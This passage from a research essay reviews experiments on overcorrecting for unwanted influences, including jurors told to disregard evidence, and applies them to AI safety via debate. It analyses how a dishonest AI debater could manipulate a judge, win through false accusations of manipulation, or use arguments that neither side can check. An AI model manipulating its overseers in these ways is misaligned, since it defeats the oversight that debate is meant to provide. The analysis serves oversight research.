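Other studies have found overcorrection when the unwanted influence was a piece of evidence rather than a subtle prime. Participants read and understood this evidence, and would have had good reason to use it if it had been valid.

*Overcorrection* (2004), an article in the *Georgetown Law Journal*, gives an example from hiring. One candidate had two positive letters of recommendation. Another had two positive letters and a negative one, which later turned out to be irrelevant. Participants thought the second candidate was better, even though the valid information about the two was the same.

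The first candidate serves as the control, so this result meets the test for overcorrection without a reversal. Each explanation for the priming reversals also fits it. Participants may have discarded mild doubts of their own along with the negative letter, the other letters may have looked warmer beside it, or participants may have overestimated the harm it had done. A fourth possibility is that they felt sorry for a candidate whose file had contained a damaging letter that did not belong there, in which case the higher rating would not be a correction.

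The article concludes from a wide range of such studies that people systematically overcorrect when they have to discount information they have already taken in. This is too strong as a general rule, because people who try to discount an anchor usually correct too little.

Strack and colleagues mention two mock trials with similar results. In a 1980 study by Hatvany and Strack, mock jurors who learned that incriminating evidence they had seen was invalid found the defendant less guilty than jurors who had never seen it. Jurors corrected less when the discredited evidence had favoured the defendant, the same asymmetry as in the ratings of Thomas.

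In the other study, Shaffer and Case (1982) hinted to some mock jurors that the defendant was gay. The hint had no effect on highly dogmatic jurors, but less dogmatic jurors were more lenient towards him than towards a heterosexual defendant. Strack and colleagues infer that these jurors were worried about prejudice and overadjusted. That is plausible, but the comparison does not show that they had any prejudice to correct, and some may simply have sympathised with him.

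Stronger evidence may provoke a larger correction. Schul and Goren's *When strong evidence has less impact than weak evidence* reports three experiments in which mock jurors read several testimonies, one of which made either a strong or a weak case for guilt. Jurors asked to ignore the strong testimony "overadjusted" compared with those asked to ignore the weak testimony. This comparison does not by itself prove overcorrection in the strict sense, which would mean judging guilt less likely than jurors who had read neither testimony. The weak testimony may still have somewhat raised the judgments of guilt made by jurors asked to ignore it.

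These experiments have weaknesses, and all but Schul and Goren's are single studies from decades ago. But the failure of hostile priming gives no particular reason to doubt them, because explaining why a negative letter would lower a reader's opinion of a candidate does not require a theory of unconscious influence. The same applies to the dislikable speaker in the experiments by Petty and colleagues, whom attentive readers found more persuasive after a warning about bias.

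### A harsher judgment that may not be a correction

Someone whose judgment shifts in the opposite direction from an influence may be resisting pressure rather than correcting a bias. Moore and Pierce (2016), in *Reactance to Transgressors*, tried to distinguish between these explanations after finding that police officers seemed to treat drunk drivers more severely on the drivers' birthdays.

Moore and Pierce examined more than 134,000 arrests for drunk driving in Washington State. Officers could decide whether to arrest a driver whose blood alcohol was just below the legal limit of 0.08%, but had no choice above it. Birthdays were more common among arrested drivers below the limit than among those above it. Moore and Pierce estimate that, near the limit, a birthday raised a driver's chance of arrest by about half, although this estimate was only marginally significant.

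Overcorrection is a natural explanation, because people seem to believe that birthdays make authorities lenient. In an online survey, 306 people imagined that an officer had stopped them when they were just under the limit. Of those who also imagined telling the officer it was their birthday, 25% expected to be arrested, compared with 45% of those whose scenario didn't mention a birthday. An officer who shared this belief and wanted to be fair might compensate by being too strict.

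Moore and Pierce preferred a different explanation, reactance. People who feel pushed towards a decision may do the opposite to preserve their freedom to choose. An officer who hears that it is the driver's birthday may take this as a request for a favour.

They tested both explanations in the laboratory with a supposed essay competition. Participants marked three essays and could nominate them for prizes. The best essay was 13 words over the 500-word limit, which made it ineligible, so participants had to decide whether to enforce the rule. In the first experiment, with 157 participants, those who read that the writer's birthday was coming up felt more pressure on their freedom to choose. Participants who felt more pressure were more likely to deny the writer a prize.

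The second experiment, with 101 participants, tested overcorrection. Half read about the writer's birthday. Half read a warning that what we know about people can bias our assessments of them, and a request to be as unbiased as possible. If the harshness came from overcorrection, the warning should have made participants even harsher towards the writer with a birthday.

The warning did not increase the birthday's effect. Without the warning, the birthday made the odds that a participant would deny the prize 5.5 times as high, which was just significant. With the warning, the reported figures imply that the birthday made those odds only about 1.5 times as high. The difference between the two effects was not significant (p = 0.31), and overcorrection would predict a larger effect with the warning.

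Moore and Pierce say they rule out overcompensation for bias, but the experiment was too small for that. The margin of error is so wide that the warning could have roughly tripled the effect of the birthday. Participants who had not read the warning may also have been wary already, since a writer who mentions a birthday while hoping for a prize is an obvious source of bias. If so, the warning would have had little effect. The result is some evidence for reactance and weak evidence against overcorrection.

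Overcorrection and reaction against pressure are difficult to tell apart from behavior alone. An officer who overcorrects wants to treat the driver like any other but misjudges how much to adjust. An officer who reacts against pressure may not have that aim, and learning the true size of the bias would not make them more lenient.

### What makes people correct too far

People are more likely to overcorrect if something enlarges the correction or if the bias was small to begin with.

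People are more likely to correct for an influence when its source is obvious. According to Bless and Schwarz, people are more likely to notice an unwanted influence when it is extreme, poorly disguised, or comes from outside rather than from their own thoughts. A formally withdrawn letter is about as obvious as an influence can be. But noticing the source is not enough to make people overcorrect. Participants in Wilson and colleagues' anchoring experiment corrected too little even when a warning identified the number as the influence.

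The size of the correction depends more on what people believe about the source. Most people probably expect a damning letter or an unlikable speaker to affect them more than an irrelevant number would. The asymmetry between positive and negative information also fits this explanation, if Strack and colleagues are right that people think negative information sways them more.

People may overcorrect less when they can recompute a judgment. Strack and colleagues note that attention to the earlier list of names reduced false-fame errors without producing the opposite error, perhaps because participants did not have to guess how much to adjust their judgments.

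When a bias is weak, overcorrection is most likely among the people who least needed to correct, such as the attentive readers in Petty and colleagues' second study.

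## Instructions to disregard evidence in court

Lawyers in a trial often object to evidence that the jury has already heard. A court judge who upholds the objection can tell the jurors to ignore the evidence. Sklansky (2013) describes this "instruction to disregard" as a familiar feature of American trials. It is the closest established practice to an AI debate in which one debater objects to the other's tactics, and psychologists have tested it for decades.

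American appeal courts generally presume that jurors follow instructions to disregard evidence. *Can Judges Ignore Inadmissible Information?* (Wistrich, Guthrie and Rachlinski, 2005) quotes Supreme Court Justice Robert Jackson, who called a similar assumption "unmitigated fiction".

### Which conditions the instruction meets

An instruction to disregard names the evidence that should not count, so it ought to make jurors aware of that evidence's influence, but some jurors don't take the instruction in. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's instructions to mock jurors included a warning about misinformation. Only 6.5% mentioned the warning when they summarised the instructions, and 25% did not remember it even when asked about it directly. The warning had no effect on their decisions.

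The direction of the influence is usually obvious, as when a confession makes a defendant look guilty, but it can be open to argument. Wistrich and colleagues note that people tend to take a woman's history of casual sex as a sign that she consented to the encounter in question, but that it could equally make her more credible, because she had never accused anyone before.

Judges do not tell jurors how large the bias is, because they cannot know how much a confession has influenced a particular juror.

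Jurors control how they vote, but they have less control over how they understand the rest of the case. Wistrich and colleagues illustrate this with a vague passage about sorting things into piles and not doing too many at once. Once readers learn that its title is "washing clothes", they can no longer read it as they did before. Similarly, a juror who has heard a confession may hear guilt in a defendant's nervous answers, which makes it hard to reach a new verdict from the remaining evidence alone.

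A juror's motivation to disregard evidence depends on why the law excludes it. Some rules keep out evidence that would mislead jurors, while others keep out evidence that may well be true, in order to protect something else, such as a client's freedom to speak openly to a lawyer. A juror who wants to reach the right verdict has a reason to follow the first kind of rule but may resent the second.

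According to *Beyond Instructions to Disregard*, the objection itself can also make the testimony seem more important to jurors by showing them that a lawyer is worried about it.

### What mock jurors do

Steblay, Hosch and colleagues (2006), in *The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence*, combined 175 tests from 48 studies with 8,474 participants. They found that inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it favored, and that instructions to ignore it did not effectively eliminate the effect. They also found that jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

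Results vary a great deal between individual studies. In an early University of Chicago study described by Wistrich and colleagues, 30 mock juries heard a recorded trial about a car accident. Juries awarded an average of $33,000 when they learned that the defendant was uninsured and $37,000 when they learned that he was insured. When the judge told them to disregard the insurance, the average rose to $46,000. With so few juries, the last increase could be due to chance, but several later studies also found that instructions backfired.

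A 1997 experiment by Kassin and Sommers suggests that whether jurors disregard evidence depends partly on why the judge excluded it. Students read about a murder case with weak evidence, and 24% convicted. When the case also included a wiretapped call in which the defendant incriminated himself, 79% convicted. When the judge excluded the call because the police had no warrant, 55% still convicted. When the judge excluded it because the recording was too unclear to make out, 24% convicted, the same as among students who had never heard of the call.

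Explaining to jurors why they should disregard evidence does not always help. Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1995 study by Kerri Pickel in which a legal explanation did not help. The explanations that do may be those that give jurors reason to doubt the evidence itself.

Engel, Golder and Rahal (2024), in *Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?*, compared several wordings in experiments with 1,432 American participants. The case was a deliberately ambiguous theft, and the inadmissible evidence was a wiretapped admission by the defendant. Their results imply these conviction rates:

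| What participants heard | Convicted |
|---|---|
| No wiretap | 56% |
| Wiretap, no instruction | 94% |
| Wiretap, told to disregard it | 82% |
| Wiretap, told that it violated the defendant's constitutional rights | 83% |
| Wiretap, told that disregarding it is difficult and takes effort | 75% |
| Wiretap, offered a bonus for matching the majority who had not heard it | 75% |

Every instruction reduced convictions, but none brought them down to 56%. Giving a legal reason worked no better than the plain instruction. Engel and colleagues recruited the groups in several waves, so participants with and without instructions may have differed in other ways. Such differences are unlikely to explain a gap as large as that between 56% and 94%.

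The bonus should have given participants a motive to work out what they would have thought without the wiretap. But most participants who had not heard the wiretap voted guilty, so anyone who predicted the majority correctly would have voted guilty too. A high conviction rate in the group offered the bonus is therefore not evidence that participants failed to correct for the wiretap.

Engel and colleagues also told some participants that the defendant had a previous conviction for an attempted break-in. To their surprise, this did not make a guilty verdict more likely, and neither did several variations on it. But participants whom the court judge told to ignore the conviction voted guilty between 40% and 48% of the time, compared with 56% for those who had never heard about it. They seem to have corrected for a bias they did not have. The evidence for this is weak, because only the 40% figure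 differed significantly from 56%, and that difference was no longer significant after adjusting for the number of comparisons.

How well jurors disregard evidence also depends on how unusual it is and how strong the other evidence is. Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009) found that mock jurors could ignore inadmissible evidence when it was neutral but not when it was unusual. In a 1973 study that Wistrich and colleagues cite, an incriminating tape that mock jurors were told to disregard still swayed them when the other evidence was weak, but made no difference when that evidence was strong.

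### Suspicion about motives

*Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) describes earlier experiments that made jurors suspicious of why they were hearing the evidence. In one, the defence lawyer's objection questioned the prosecutor's motives for introducing it, and convictions fell to about the level among jurors who had never heard the evidence. A court judge could not question those motives without appearing partial, but an opposing lawyer or debater could.

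Sandberg and colleagues combined suspicion with three other measures. They gave jurors a substantive reason to disregard the evidence, asked them to commit to disregarding it, and had them advise future jurors. Jurors who received all four measures convicted less often than the comparison groups. In the second study, one comparison group had never heard the inadmissible evidence, so a conviction rate below that group's would be overcorrection.

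### What court judges do

Wistrich and colleagues gave written cases to 265 sitting judges at five conferences. Some saw only the admissible facts, while others also saw information they were supposed to disregard. In most of the cases, the judges first ruled on the evidence themselves.

| Evidence to disregard | Decision without it | Decision after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's demand for $175,000 in settlement talks | $1,396,000 awarded | $612,000 awarded |
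| Plaintiff's demand for $10 million in settlement talks | $808,000 awarded | $2,210,000 awarded |
| Plaintiff's damaging admission to his own lawyer | 56% found for the plaintiff | 29% |
| Sexual history of a woman who reported a rape | 49% convicted | 20% |
| Injured plaintiff's old fraud convictions | $778,000 awarded | $685,000 awarded |
| Information prosecutors had promised not to use at sentencing | 78 months in prison | 86 months |
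| Drugs and a gun that a police search had uncovered | 24% found the search justified | 28% |
| Confession after police refused a request for a lawyer | 18% convicted | 21% |

*Awards and sentences are averages. For the admission to a lawyer, sexual history, fraud convictions, prosecutors' information and confession, the last column covers only court judges who excluded the evidence.*

The court judges failed to disregard the settlement demands, the conversation with the lawyer, the sexual history and the prosecutors' information. The effect of the fraud convictions was marginally significant. The search results and the confession had no detectable effect.

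Court judges who chose to exclude evidence may differ from those who admitted it, which complicates the comparison. In the rape case, 35 judges excluded the sexual history and 13 admitted it. If the history had not influenced the 35, nearly all of the 13 would have to be judges who would have convicted had they not known about it. That is unlikely, because a judge inclined to convict would have had little reason to let the defence use the history.

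The two successes are also less certain than the failures. Wistrich and colleagues calculate that in the confession case they had a 93% chance of detecting an effect of 30 percentage points, but only about a 26% chance of detecting one of 10 points, so they could have missed a modest influence.

They doubt that respect for constitutional rights explains the successes, since court judges presumably take a client's right to speak privately to a lawyer just as seriously. They suggest that court judges may be more careful when a higher court is likely to review the decision. For searches, court judges may also follow a rule of thumb, such as refusing to accept an officer's word that a car smelled of drugs. That rule gives the same answer whatever the police found in the car, so a court judge who follows it has no bias to estimate.

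Court judges may have sensed the confession's influence and demanded stronger proof to compensate. This adjustment would have required them to guess the size of the influence about right. Some judges did not trust themselves to disregard the talk with the lawyer and wrote on the questionnaire that they would withdraw from the case. One drew an extra box for that answer and ticked it.

### Jurors' theories of bias

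*Flexible Corrections of Juror Judgments* (Wegener, Kerr and colleagues, 2000) applies the flexible correction model to jury instructions. If the model is right, an instruction to disregard evidence gives jurors a reason to correct their judgment, but how they correct it depends on their naive theories of how the evidence affected them. A juror who thinks a confession barely affected them will correct very little, while one who thinks it affected them strongly may acquit a defendant they would otherwise have convicted.

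The wording should therefore matter most when it changes what jurors believe about the bias. An instruction that calls the evidence hard to disregard suggests that the evidence has a large influence. In the experiments by Engel and colleagues, this wording counteracted the wiretap evidence better than the plain instruction did. But it also produced the 40% conviction rate among participants who had heard about the earlier break-in, which had not biased them. The differences between wordings are small enough to be due to chance, but the model would predict them if this wording made jurors correct more whether or not they were biased.

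Wistrich and colleagues cite a 1999 study by Fleming, Wegener and Petty, which suggests that jurors who learn that evidence is inadmissible may change how they vote but not what they privately think. That would be adjustment rather than recomputation, so a juror might still argue for guilt during deliberation.

### Evidence of guilt and evidence of innocence

Hatvany and Strack's mock jurors corrected more for discredited evidence of guilt than for discredited evidence of innocence. *Inadmissible evidence and juror verdicts* (Thompson, Fong and Rosenhan, 1981) reports a similar asymmetry among 288 mock jurors who watched a videotaped trial. Inadmissible evidence swayed them only when it favoured acquittal.

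The court judges' verdicts also fit this pattern. The judges disregarded a confession that pointed to guilt, but not evidence of sexual history that helped the defendant.

Strack and his colleagues would attribute the asymmetry to people's belief that negative information influences them more than positive information does. But jurors may think it worse to convict an innocent person than to acquit a guilty one. If so, when they are unsure how much to correct, they would choose the correction that favours the defendant, whatever they believe about bias.

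Neither explanation makes the asymmetry a general rule. The wiretaps in the experiments by Kassin and Sommers and by Engel and colleagues pointed to guilt, and many participants used them despite being told to disregard them. The information that prosecutors had promised not to use also lengthened the sentence, although the defendant had already been convicted.

### Unable or unwilling?

Jurors who use a true but inadmissible confession may reach a more accurate verdict. If they think the rule excluding it is wrong and use the confession on purpose, they are breaking the law, but the confession has not contaminated their judgment in Wilson and Brekke's sense, because they want it to influence them. Their failure to follow the instruction then does not show whether they could have corrected for its influence.

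Good evidence supports this objection. Kassin and Sommers's students convicted much less often when they had reason to think the recording was useless than when the only problem was that the police lacked a warrant. Dietvorst and Simonsohn (2019), cited by Engel and colleagues, conclude that people purposely use information they should ignore, but can be persuaded not to.

Wistrich and colleagues considered the objection but thought inability was the better explanation. They argue that court judges generally try to follow the rules, and that no sense of justice would lead them to award more money because a plaintiff had demanded more. This argument is convincing for the $10 million demand, which any plaintiff could make, but less so for the $175,000 demand, because a court judge might deliberately hesitate to award a plaintiff several times what he would have accepted. For the sexual history,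 their results don't show which explanation is correct.

A better test is whether people disregard information once they learn that it is false, since people who want to be accurate then have no reason to keep using it. Even on this test, the courtroom evidence is disputed. In *The Discrediting Effect in Eyewitness Testimony*, Kennedy and Haygood (1992) recount that Elizabeth Loftus found in 1974 that almost as many people voted guilty after hearing a discredited eyewitness as after hearing a credible one. They also describe how other researchers then challenged this conclusion.

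Wistrich and colleagues describe a clearer experiment from outside the courtroom, by Golding and Hauselt. Participants rated how nice a teaching assistant was, from 1 to 10. Those who had heard nothing bad about her gave her 9.33 on average, and those who had heard an unpleasant story about her gave her 6.58. The average was 6.71 when the storyteller then said she shouldn't have repeated the story, and 8.09 when she said she had been thinking of someone else.

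Learning that the story was about someone else removed just over half of its effect, but learning only that it was improper to repeat removed almost none. People who learned it was about someone else still rated the assistant more than a point below the 9.33 she received from people who hadn't heard the story. Some may have doubted the retraction, but they had no legal rule to object to and no obvious reason to punish her for someone else's actions.

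In another experiment, by Ross, Lepper and Hubbard, students tried to tell real suicide notes from fake ones and received invented scores. The experimenters later admitted that all the notes were fake, but students with high scores still expected to do well at a real version of the task, and students with low scores expected to do badly. One student had explained her high score by her love of the poet Sylvia Plath, who killed herself, and she still had that explanation after the admission discredited her score.

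## What a warning from an opposing debater gives the judge

The judge in an AI debate hears an objection from a debater who wants to win, and has to decide alone whether it is true and what to do about it. When a court judge tells jurors to disregard evidence, they at least know that someone with no stake in the verdict has ruled on the objection.

### How AI debate works

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems through debate on tasks too complicated for people to judge directly. People can train a robot to grip a block by showing it how. They may not be able to demonstrate a backflip, but they can recognise a good one and reward it. Neither method works for an answer with a flaw that people cannot spot. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but people might not be able to tell whether the criticism was fair. They would then need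 the first system's reply, and so on until the disagreement came down to something they could judge.

In the simplest version, two AI systems each answer the same question. They take turns making short statements, and then a human judge decides which gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. Developers train the debaters on the results of many such debates, and can use the same model for both sides. Because human judges' time is expensive, another model can learn to predict their verdicts and judge most of the debates. Once trained, the system can answer questions without holding a debate.

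Suppose two debaters are arguing over where the judge should go on holiday. One says Alaska and the other says Bali. The first objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If the first has no answer, Bali wins. The debaters have left out most of what anyone could say about the two places. Irving and colleagues argue that one line of argument is still good evidence about the rest if both debaters are strong, because each would have used a better line if there were one.

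In another example from Irving and colleagues, a debater states how many prime numbers there are up to a very large number, and how many of them lie in the lower half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. The opponent says which half is wrong, the first debater splits that half again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. Irving and colleagues prove that perfect debaters could settle any problem in a class called PSPACE, roughly the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. They call this only an analogy. The proof uses an algorithm as the judge, so it doesn't account for a debater's ability to charm a person.

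The proposal depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, a liar will tend to lose to an honest opponent, and training should make both debaters honest. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question. They worry partly about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with it.

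Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, stated explicitly that debate depends on human judgment and asked social scientists to help test this dependence. They described debate as an amplifier. A good judge can follow arguments they would never have thought of, and so reaches better answers than they could alone. A judge who accepts anything that flatters a prejudice rewards debaters for flattering it, and the answers get worse. Irving and Askell suspected that a threshold of ability separates these outcomes, but did not know which side of it people are on.

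### The case for relying on an honest opponent

Irving and colleagues considered a debater who tries to "mind hack" the judge, manipulating them into something dangerous through text alone. They thought one short sentence was unlikely to be enough, and that the opponent could win by pointing out the attempt. Irving and Askell write that a debater can also point out the judge's biases. They hope debates with a biased judge could still have unbiased outcomes, as long as the judge is "willing to adjust" when a debater exposes the bias.

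Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If one debater manipulates the judge, the other can recognise it.
2. The other debater gains by telling the judge.
3. The judge can tell a true accusation from a false one.
4. A judge who accepts a true accusation removes the influence from their judgment.
5. Manipulation therefore doesn't pay, and training discourages it.

An opponent has a motive to warn the judge about manipulation because the rules make one debater's loss the other's win. It also has a good chance of recognising manipulation if the debaters are equally capable, as they should be when one model plays both sides. Irving and colleagues warn that a debater who is too strong could tell lies the other cannot refute. Even matched debaters may fail to find a flaw. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) discusses "obfuscated arguments", which contain a mistake that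 neither debater can feasibly locate.

The steps about the judge are much less secure. A judge who is "willing to adjust" meets only one of Wilson and Brekke's conditions, the motivation to correct. The judge also has to know that the influence affected their judgment, in which direction and by how much, and be able to undo it.

### What the judge still lacks after an accusation

An accusation can make a judge aware of an influence far more precisely than a general warning can. In one prompt, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) gives a model judge only a general instruction to ignore persuasive language. An opposing debater can quote the offending sentence, name the trick and explain how it works, so the judge doesn't have to detect it without help.

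A judge may accept that the trick works on other people without believing it worked on them. This seems to have happened when Wilson and colleagues warned people about anchors. The bias blind spot also persists after an accusation. A judge who examines their own thinking will find arguments for the accused debater's answer that seem sound.

The direction of the influence is clearer in a debate than in many experiments, because there are usually two answers and a debater presumably pushes the judge towards their own. But jargon that impresses one judge may irritate another. If the irritated judge is then told that jargon makes debaters seem more credible, they may mark down the debater who used it a second time, when they should be correcting in that debater's favour.

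The accuser cannot see how far a trick has moved the judge's opinion and can only guess. A debater trained on thousands of verdicts might know how much the trick sways judges on average, which participants in the anchoring experiments were not told. But the trick may sway this judge more or less than average, and the accuser gains by exaggerating its effect. The judge cannot check the accuser's estimate. If the flexible correction model is right, the judge will correct for however much influence the accuser convinces them the trick had.

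An accusation does little to motivate the judge to correct a bias. A judge who wants the right answer already wanted it before the accusation, and one who thinks debaters deserve some credit for eloquence sees nothing to correct. The accusation could even backfire, because insisting that the judge has fallen for a trick puts pressure on them, and a judge who reacts against pressure may side with the accused debater.

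The warning also doesn't give the judge more control. They can change their verdict at will, but they can't decide to find a fluent argument unconvincing, or read the rest of the debate as though they had never seen the argument.

### Flaws of content and effects of presentation

The missing conditions matter less when the opponent points out a flaw in the content of an argument, such as a false claim or a fallacy. Irving and colleagues describe an informal game in which two people debate whether a hidden picture shows a cat or a dog. The honest debater says a small rectangle contains the cat's green eye. The liar says the green is a blade of grass. The honest debater replies that grass would continue to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green.

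The judge can drop the blade of grass and recompute the answer from what remains, without needing to know how persuasive the blade was. The opponent has given the judge a reason they lacked, much as a teacher supplies a rule of probability.

Recomputation can leave some of the influence in place, as it did after the retracted story about the teaching assistant, and a judge can make new mistakes while rethinking. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a model judge that rejected a correct computer program even though both debaters agreed it was correct. The judge had invented a bug that the preceding line of the program ruled out. It had been prompted to construct its own counterexample, which seems to have encouraged the invention.

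Effects of presentation, such as order, fluency and length, are harder to deal with. Suppose a debater goes first, writes smoothly, and makes three fair points at twice the necessary length. Every sentence may be true. The opponent can tell the judge that they are overrating those points, but the judge has no claim to discard and hasn't seen the points presented any other way, so they can only adjust their assessment. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognises it as one, and a long, true paragraph doesn't look like a flaw.

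The same bias may or may not show up in what a debater says. Irving and Askell suggest testing debate on a well-known hiring bias, in which employers respond differently to otherwise identical CVs depending on whether the name sounds white or African American. They think an argument that relied on the name might sound obviously racist and put some judges off. That would help if someone had to state the argument. But Ms Green's only stated objection to Mr Jones is that he is arrogant. If a debater repeated it, the opponent would have nothing to expose unless the interview had been recorded.

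### False accusations

Experimenters who warn participants about a bias usually have no stake in which answer the participants give, but a debater does. An accusation can change the verdict whether or not it is true, so a dishonest debater has an incentive to accuse an honest one. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) mentions debates between people in which judges chose the wrong answer because the dishonest debater had convinced them that the honest one was lying.

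*Debate Minus Factored Cognition* raises a similar problem for objections in general. Even if every dishonest argument has a sound rebuttal, every argument, honest or not, may also have a "pseudo-defeater", an unsound rebuttal that convinces the judge at first. "My opponent is manipulating you" could serve as a pseudo-defeater for almost any argument, because it doesn't depend on what the opponent said.

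If accusations sway judges and carry no penalty, a debater who doesn't make them gives up an advantage. Training would then push both debaters to accuse each other in every debate. The judge would learn nothing from an accusation, because the debater would have made it whether or not it was true.

### An example in log-odds

The numbers in this example are invented. The log-odds of an answer are the natural logarithm of the odds that it is right. Zero means a probability of 0.5, positive numbers favour the answer, and separate pieces of evidence can be added together.

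Suppose the honest debater's evidence adds 1.0 to the log-odds of the true answer. If the judge saw nothing else, they would believe that answer with probability 0.73. The other debater's manipulation subtracts 1.5, which brings the total to −0.5 and the probability to 0.38. Now suppose one debater accuses the other of manipulation, and the judge believes the accusation.

| What the judge corrects for | Correction | Log-odds of the true answer | Probability |
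|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, despite the manipulation | 0 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| A true accusation, in part | 0.8 | +0.3 | 0.57 |
| A true accusation, in full | 1.5 | +1.0 | 0.73 |
| A false accusation against the honest debater, in part | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.55 |
| A false accusation against the honest debater, in full | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.38 |

In the last two rows there was no manipulation, so the judge began at 0.73. A full correction takes them down to 0.38, where successful manipulation would have left them. The dishonest debater got this result through the accusation alone, without any tricks of style.

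The partial correction of 0.8 undercorrects for real manipulation, but if the judge only has to name a winner, it gives the right one whether the accusation is true or false. With these numbers, any correction between 0.5 and 1.0 would. In general, if the honest evidence is worth e and the manipulation m, the correction has to be more than m − e and less than e, which is possible only if the manipulation is less than twice as strong as the evidence. If the manipulation were worth 2.5, for example, a true accusation would call for a correction of more than 1.5, but anything over 1.0 would let a false accuser win. The judge knows neither e nor m, so they could choose a correction that works only by luck or long experience.

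A true accusation can also lead the judge to the wrong answer. Suppose the honest debater's evidence is worth +1.0 and padding adds another +0.5, so the judge starts at +1.5, a probability of 0.82. The opponent, who is defending the false answer, correctly points out the padding. If the judge takes off 0.5, they end up at 0.73, where the evidence alone would have put them. If they are indignant and take off 2.0, they end up at 0.38 and choose the false answer.

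### How far to correct

How far the judge should correct depends on how much likelier an accusation is when it is true than when it is false. Call this ratio r. If accused debaters who really are manipulating the judge attract an accusation 80% of the time, and innocent ones 20% of the time, r is 4. Bayes' rule then gives the odds that the accusation is true:

odds after the accusation = r × odds before it

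The correction with the smallest mean squared error in log-odds is q × m, where q is the resulting probability that the accusation is true and m is how far real manipulation shifts the judge's log-odds. The table uses a prior probability of 20% that the accused was manipulating the judge and, as before, m = 1.5. It doesn't account for anything the arguments themselves reveal about who is cheating.

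| r | Chance that the accusation is true | Best correction | Belief in the true answer if the accusation is true | Belief in the true answer if it is false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 33% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 50% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 80% | 1.20 | 0.67 | 0.45 |

*A true accusation here comes from the honest debater, and a false one from the dishonest debater.*

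When r is 1, the accusation doesn't change the judge's estimate of the chance of manipulation. A judge who saw a 20% chance of manipulation had reason to subtract 0.30 before the accusation was made. If both debaters always accuse each other and the judge suspects them equally, the two corrections cancel out.

A full correction is better than none only if the accusation is more likely true than false. If the prior probability of manipulation is 20%, this requires an r above 4. A judge who corrects in full whenever a debater alleges manipulation therefore assumes that debaters rarely do so without cause.

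Irving and colleagues suggest a rule that avoids the question of size. The judge could punish a debater whom the opponent has shown to be misleading, even if the debate's original question then goes unanswered. The judge would only have to decide whether the accusation was true. But a false accusation that the judge believed would then win the debate outright. Michael and colleagues chose not to tell their judges to punish exposed lies as heavily as possible, because honest debaters sometimes make mistakes and it can be hard to establish that a debater lied.

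### What defenders of debate can reply

Defenders can point out that the accused debater gets to answer. *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk on research at New York University and the AI company Anthropic, describes debates in which debaters have to back factual claims with evidence, such as a scientific paper or code the judge can run. If a debater accuses the opponent of misquoting a source, the judge can check the source. A false accusation is likely to hurt the debater who makes it, so r should be high.

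This reply works well for flaws of content but much less well for effects of presentation, because the accused debater cannot prove that a fluent paragraph didn't sway the judge. Accusations about presentation are easy to make and hard to refute, so their r is probably close to 1. They are also the ones for which the judge has to rely on adjustment.

Judges can also learn from feedback. Michael and colleagues told their judges the correct answer after every debate so that they could learn from their mistakes. Over many debates, a judge might find out how often accusations are justified, and whether they tend to correct too much or too little. Judges can't get this information about r and the size of the bias from a single accusation.

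However, feedback requires questions with known answers, and the purpose of debate is to handle questions without them. A judge who learns that a verdict was wrong also doesn't learn which influence caused the error. And if the debaters are still training, they may have changed their tactics by the time the judge has learned to discount the old ones. The speaker in the talk concedes that human judgment may have blind spots that no amount of training removes. As a partial remedy, the speaker suggests letting judges stay at 50–50 unless they have a fully satisfactory case for one answer. A judge who can't tell whether an accusation is true would then at least not be confidently wrong, although a dishonest debater who expected to lose could use accusations to force a draw.

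Another possibility is to limit how often a debater can object. *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* considers a debate in which one side defends a claim, the other attacks it, and people answer the simple questions that the arguments depend on. The attacker may overrule human answers it considers mistaken, but only for a small fixed share of the questions. If both debaters had unlimited ability, the defender would win exactly when it had an argument that could survive that many errors.

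Choosing which questions to count is difficult. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters could steer towards strange questions that people nearly always get wrong. A limit also reduces only the number of accusations, so a dishonest attacker can still use every accusation it is allowed against correct answers.

Finally, defenders can say that judges don't have to be right every time. If honest debaters win 55% of their debates, honesty earns more reward than lying, and training will favour it even though the judge is wrong in 45% of cases. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence that honest debaters have an advantage. In its experiments, model debaters were more persuasive when arguing for the correct answer, and this advantage grew as they became more persuasive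 overall.

This is the best of the replies because it doesn't require anyone to correct a bias accurately. But training reinforces whatever wins, so honesty's advantage has to hold against the most effective manipulation a debater can find, including false accusations, and not only on average over the debates held so far. The 2025 safety case therefore requires that a debater never do better with a dishonest answer than with an honest one when both debaters play as well as they can. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) goes further, with a protocol in which honesty is the best strategy on each individual question and the opponent can find a flawed step for the human judge to check. This helps with mistakes in an argument, provided the judge recognises the flaw.

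If a trick of presentation leads most judges to the wrong answer on some kind of question, adding more judges would not help. Irving and Askell note that a majority vote improves judgments that are slightly better than chance but worsens those that are slightly worse than chance.

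## What experiments with debate judges show

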